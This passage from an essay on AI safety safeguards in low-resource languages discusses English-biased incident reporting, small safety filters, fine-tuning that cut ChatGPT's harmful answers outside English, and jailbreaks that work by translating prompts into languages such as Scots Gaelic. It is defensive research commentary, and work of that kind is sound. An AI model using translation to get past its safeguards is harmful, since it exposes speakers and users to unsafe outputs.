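Gaikwad argues that developers who wait for reports of harm before fixing problems are less likely to hear about harm to Yoruba speakers, because public records of AI incidents come mostly from English-language news. Similarly, low use can result from poor service rather than a lack of demand.

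Protection can require only a small model or little training data. Azime and colleagues trained a filter with 270 million parameters that is competitive with much larger ones in the ten languages they studied. Deng and colleagues used 500 training examples to cut ChatGPT's average rate of harmful answers outside English from 10.2% to 4.0%, though its accuracy on general tests fell by about five points.

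The argument is therefore a reasonable case against treating translation into Scots Gaelic as a leading threat, but a weak one for leaving Swahili or Hausa speakers with untested safeguards. A proper test would require messages that speakers of those languages wrote themselves. Yong and colleagues called for such tests in 2023, but the later studies above still used prompts originally written in English.
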